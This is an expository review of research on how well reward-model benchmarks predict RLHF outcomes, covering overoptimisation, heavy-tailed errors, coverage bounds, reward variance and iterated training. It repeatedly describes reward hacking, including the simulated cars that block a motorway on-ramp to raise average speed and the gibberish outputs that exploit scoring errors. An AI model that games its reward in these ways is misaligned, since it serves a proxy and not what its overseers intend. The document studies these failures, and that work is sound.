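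The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier sets of personal preferences. This is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, because a random ranking of six models would match or exceed 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

One reward model accounts for most of the disagreement. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy, 54% on average, but came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The paper's confidence intervals for each model's accuracy are narrow because there are many answer pairs, but the correlations are still calculated from a small number of reward models.

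The PPO results also suggest unstable training. After training with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society. The reward model's benchmark accuracy was 67% on lifestyle and 72% on society, so it did not predict the drop. Training used no KL penalty, which may have contributed to the drop.

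### Can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that the best policies come from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues trained these reward models for different numbers of steps to vary their accuracy, which ranged from 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. They then trained policies with PPO and looked for the combination of reward model and training length that gave the best result.

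For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy. Chen and colleagues suggest that such reward models give more suitable rewards and that highly accurate ones lead to overfitting. But the rewards from the models that produced the best policies did not differ consistently from those of the most accurate models. They were higher and more variable for relevance, higher and less variable for factuality, and lower and more variable for completeness.

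A separate set of reward models scored the trained policies, with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. These scoring models were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test, so their errors could have affected which policy looked best.

Chance could also produce this result. If ten reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten, and the model that did would usually rank somewhere in the middle for accuracy. The experiment is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that more accuracy stops helping beyond a certain point. The nine Tülu-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment show such a plateau.

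A more accurate reward model can still produce a worse policy, as the Llama-based ones did. One possible reason is that every error lowers accuracy, while *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that not all errors are harmful.

### Newer benchmarks and graders

Benchmarks have become more specialised. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists benchmarks for long documents, maths and answers about images, among others. A narrower benchmark can more closely match the prompts a team will train on, which should help if results depend on the prompts as much as Wen and colleagues found.

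*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) introduces a reward model benchmark for search programs that must base their answers on several sources. The paper reports training a search program with each of two reward models and having an independent language model grade its work from 1 to 7. With the more accurate reward model, the share of work graded 5 or higher rose from 19% to 40%. With the other, the share ended about ten percentage points lower. The paper presents this as support for the benchmark, but with only two reward models, the more accurate one would come out ahead half the time by chance.

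*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares seven language models as graders during training. It measures their accuracy, F1 and Spearman correlation against trusted graders on professional questions in finance and law. The graders differed widely on these metrics, but in law the policies trained with them scored within a few points of each other. In finance, graders with a higher F1 did not consistently produce better policies, and the policy trained with GPT-oss-120B, one of the larger graders, scored lower than several others.

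## Why a good score before training may not survive training

In the experiments above, a reward model could be good at choosing among a policy's outputs and still be poor at training that policy. This can happen for several reasons. Maximising a score favours outputs that the reward model overrates, and it moves the policy towards outputs that the test did not contain. A reward model can also rank outputs correctly but score them too similarly for the policy to learn quickly. Some ranking errors also do far more harm than others, but accuracy weights them all equally.

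### Selection favours overrated outputs

Suppose true rewards and a reward model's scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and each is expressed in standard deviations from its average. An output with a score of $s$ then has an average true reward of $rs$. Best-of-n picks the highest of $n$ scores, whose expected value is $M_n$, so

$$\text{expected true gain} = r\,M_n$$

For 16 outputs, $M_n$ is 1.77. At $r = 0.7$, the true gain is 1.24. The remaining 0.53 is overestimation, because picking the top score selects for luck as well as quality.

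| Outputs per prompt | Gain in score | True gain at r = 0.7 | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that $M_n$ is at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which explains why the gains slow down.

The overestimation grows with $n$, but the true gain never shrinks. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent normal noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the score. In their experiments, true reward rose and then fell.

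### Overoptimisation

Researchers call this fall overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it against the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 outputs and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in true reward:

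$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ determines how soon the improvement reverses. True reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so true reward peaked later. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked no better than stopping early.

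These curves date from 2022 and do not include a formula for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their theory, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy learns about them from $M$ comparisons. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$, then

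$$\text{true gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit resembles the bound on $M_n$ because the policy can do no better than find the best relevant response among those compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, so moving the policy further than $K \approx \log(pM)$ brings no guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimisation.

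In their experiments, the highest true reward reached by best-of-n closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.99 for the smallest reward models). A fit to $\log M$ was almost as good for those models, so the exact curve is uncertain. Under either fit, this reward rises slowly with more data. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

### Errors with heavy tails

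True reward can stop rising if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the true reward plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose large values become exponentially rare, as in a normal distribution, from heavy-tailed errors, whose large values become rare more slowly.

Suppose an output's score is its true reward plus an independent error, where true rewards are standard normal and the error exceeds any size $t \geq 1$ with probability $1/t^3$. Outputs that score above 10 then have an average true reward of 0.3, and those that score above 100 average 0.03, because the higher the score, the more likely it is that the error alone produced it. If the error were standard normal too, outputs scoring above 10 would have an average true reward of about 5. Kwa and colleagues prove more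 generally that, for independent errors, the average true reward of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises if the errors are heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are light-tailed.

A KL penalty does not prevent this. In the same example, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 without raising its true reward. Its KL divergence is 0.15, less than that of best-of-2. A policy that produces errors above a million in one output per 100,000 also raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. Such policies exist no matter how strict the penalty is, but training may not find them.

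The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search found high-scoring text, but the text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the score by about 0.02.

Light-tailed errors can still cause overoptimisation if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

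Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a similar case for questions with right and wrong answers. Correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Going from one sample to two helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which is pairwise accuracy. With many samples, only the highest scores matter. If wrong answers have the wider spread, they eventually win, at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

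$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose correct answers have a mean of 1 and wrong answers a mean of 0, and the standard deviation for correct answers is 1.

| Standard deviation for wrong answers | Pairwise accuracy | Wrong answers catch up at about |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 74% | 270,000 samples |
| 1.3 | 73% | 260 samples |

A one-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a thousandfold difference in how much selection the reward model can withstand. The formula only approximates where the highest scores of the two groups meet, and it assumes that the extremes of both distributions are normal, which is hard to check with few samples.

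### When the policy leaves the tested outputs

A test averages over the outputs it contains, so it gives little weight to rare outputs, which training can make common. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and a reward model scores every output exactly except for one in 10,000, which is gibberish with a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 1. The MSE is 0.0001, the correlation is above 0.999 and the pairwise accuracy is 99.98%.

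| Outputs per prompt | Chance of returning gibberish | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |

Reinforcement learning could end up producing only gibberish.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a low average error cannot rule out such failures. They measure the reward model's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on outputs of the starting policy $\pi_0$. The coverage coefficient measures how far a better policy $\pi^*$ is from the starting one:

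$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the starting policy gives once in 10,000 attempts, $C$ is 10,000. For any method of using the reward model, and any achievable limit on $C$ of at least 16, there are a true reward and a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$ for which

$$\text{regret} \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

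With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and $C$ = 10,000, the regret can be at least 0.25 on a scale where most rewards lie between 0 and 1. No threshold for the MSE is therefore safe without a limit on how far the policy moves. The theorem describes the worst case for a single prompt, so it does not imply that a given reward model will fail.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse beyond a certain $n$, and they observed this on school maths problems. Their alternative method limits how much more likely any output can become, and it did not get worse as they drew more samples.

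### A guarantee from correlation and distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, combine a test score with a penalty for leaving the tested distribution. They start from a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward ($r > 0$) on the states and actions that a base policy visits. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

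Their measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence, which for language models is Huang and colleagues' ratio for the new policy minus 1. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder, which has variance $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward on the base policy's data. A new policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain can be error.

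For best-of-n, $\chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$. With normal scores and $r = 0.7$, the bound gives:

| Outputs per prompt | Gain in score | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.23 | 1.24 |

A correlation of 0.7 therefore guarantees an improvement up to best-of-8 but not for best-of-16, although best-of-16 would give a large improvement if the data were jointly normal. The theorem assumes that the new policy only does things the base policy has some chance of doing, and that $r$ is the exact correlation on the base policy's behaviour. An estimate of $r$ from a few hundred samples can miss rare errors like the gibberish above.

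The chi-squared divergence is also large for the policies that a KL penalty misses. In the heavy-tailed example, these policies had KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003, but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, self-driving cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, so motorway traffic sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The table shows the median true reward across five runs. The usual KL penalty compares the actions of the two policies, while the chi-squared penalty compares how often they visit each state and action.

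| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in every environment, but optimising the proxy without a penalty always led to a lower true reward than the base policy's. The difference between penalties is clearest in insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses at each step add up to very different blood sugar levels. For the language model, the difference is within the variation between runs. All penalised results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which someone without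 access to the true reward could not have chosen.

If the true reward is available, one can also track its correlation with the proxy reward during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) does this for a model trained to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The correlation stayed near zero for most of the training, so this proxy may have been poor from the start.

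### Correct order with too little spread

A reward model can also fail by teaching too slowly. Razin and colleagues study the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs that a policy writes for one prompt. In the simplest kind of policy, each output $y$ has its own adjustable number, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The gradient for output $y$ is

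$$\pi(y)\left(\hat r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Since $\pi(y)^2 \leq \pi(y)$, the squares of these terms add up to at most the reward variance. If the variance is 0.0001, the whole gradient has a length of at most 0.01, however accurate the ranking is.

Razin and colleagues show that, for language models in general, a small gradient cannot grow quickly if training uses exact gradients and very small steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

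Two more theorems cover the simple policies described above. The first shows that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one raises it much faster. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good output and misranks nearly everything else. The second theorem shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy. If each model gives a high score to a different good output, each is useful only for training policies that sometimes produce the output it rewards.

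In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from other models, and made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth rewards without changing their order. They normalised all scores to a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
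|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one trained reward model worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could start to fall.

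After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on other outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, so the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own outputs, so only the sixth, artificial model separates the two explanations.

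The effect of compressed scores also depends on the training method. The main experiment used RLOO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which would undo a compression that shrank all of those scores by the same factor.

In a second experiment, with public reward models and several starting policies, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward most, so high variance helps only if the scores are roughly accurate.

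### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang and colleagues sort a reward model's errors by their effect on training. Suppose a policy can produce three outputs with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and starts with the probabilities below. The last two columns show the results of the gradient formula above, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that gives the mediocre output −1 instead of 0.8.

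| Output | True reward | Starting probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 20% | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | −1 | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, training pushes the mediocre output up 18 times as hard as the best one, because the policy already produces it far more often. Once the mediocre output dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the push towards the best output almost vanishes. With the error, only the best output becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that the error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt and a simple policy in which learning about one output does not affect the others. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, moving towards it may not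 hold training back.

Errors in how far an output scores below the policy's average make little difference, because such an output generally loses probability anyway. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces are also harmless, but only for a limited time, because the probability that counts as negligible in the theorem shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The rare gibberish in the earlier example could therefore become ruinous if training runs long enough, even if it does no harm in a short run.

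The harmful errors are high scores for bad outputs and, less obviously, middling scores for bad outputs that are common at the start of training. These middling scores can hold training back, just as the mediocre output did.

Shang and colleagues turn this into a metric, harm-aware accuracy. Each of the test examples in a set $S$ has a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y^+$ and one or more rejected outputs $y^-_k$. With $\bar r(x)$ for the average score of the policy's own outputs,

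$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_k \hat r(x,y^-_k) < \max\left\{\hat r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\right\}\right]$$

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred output 0.5 and the rejected one 1.0. This is an error under ordinary accuracy. It is also an error under harm-aware accuracy if the policy's outputs score 0.2 on average, but not if they score 2, because training would then discourage both outputs. If every test output comes from weaker models and scores below the policy's average, the reward model therefore gets 100% on harm-aware accuracy however it ranks them. The metric also doesn't penalize a low score for an excellent output, even though the policy then fails to learn to produce that output.

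To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it led to lower regret. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with no relationship. Giving more weight to outputs that the policy is likely to produce did not consistently help.

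The same reasoning applies to hand-written rewards. In another experiment, a model had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was initially much easier, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only that one, while rewarding only fully correct responses led it to learn both. The reverse also happened in some cases, so partial credit is not always a mistake.

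### Testing on the policy's own outputs

These failures may come from testing on the wrong outputs, in which case accuracy should be measured on the policy's own samples and measured again during training. Razin and colleagues' results partly support this. Among their trained reward models, those accurate on other outputs but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's outputs.

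Repeated measurement can reveal that a reward model has stopped working, but repairing it takes new training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated such repairs with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, and it decreased most when they kept the preference data from all earlier rounds. For most variants the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

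Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from replacing the reward model more often. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a fresh reward model each time, and their formula for reinforcement learning holds in every round, the final true reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The $\alpha$ term does not change, because each fresh reward model has errors and training still selects for them.

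Accuracy on fresh samples still does not measure the spread of the scores, and it gives harmless and harmful errors equal weight. It can also fall when the reward model has not changed, because the outputs of a policy that has converged on one kind of answer are harder to tell apart.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure that takes the size of the scores into account. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each output's starting probability by a weight $w(y)$ proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$, scaled to average 1. Its true gain is therefore a covariance over the starting policy's outputs:

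$$\text{true gain} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(r(y),\ w(y)\big)$$

One can estimate this gain for several reward models without training a policy, using true scores for a sample of outputs. The estimate gives overrated outputs large weights, so their errors count as much as they would after optimisation. But the formula describes the ideal policy, not how long training takes to reach it, and the estimate leaves out any output not in the sample. If one output in 10,000 is overrated gibberish, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.
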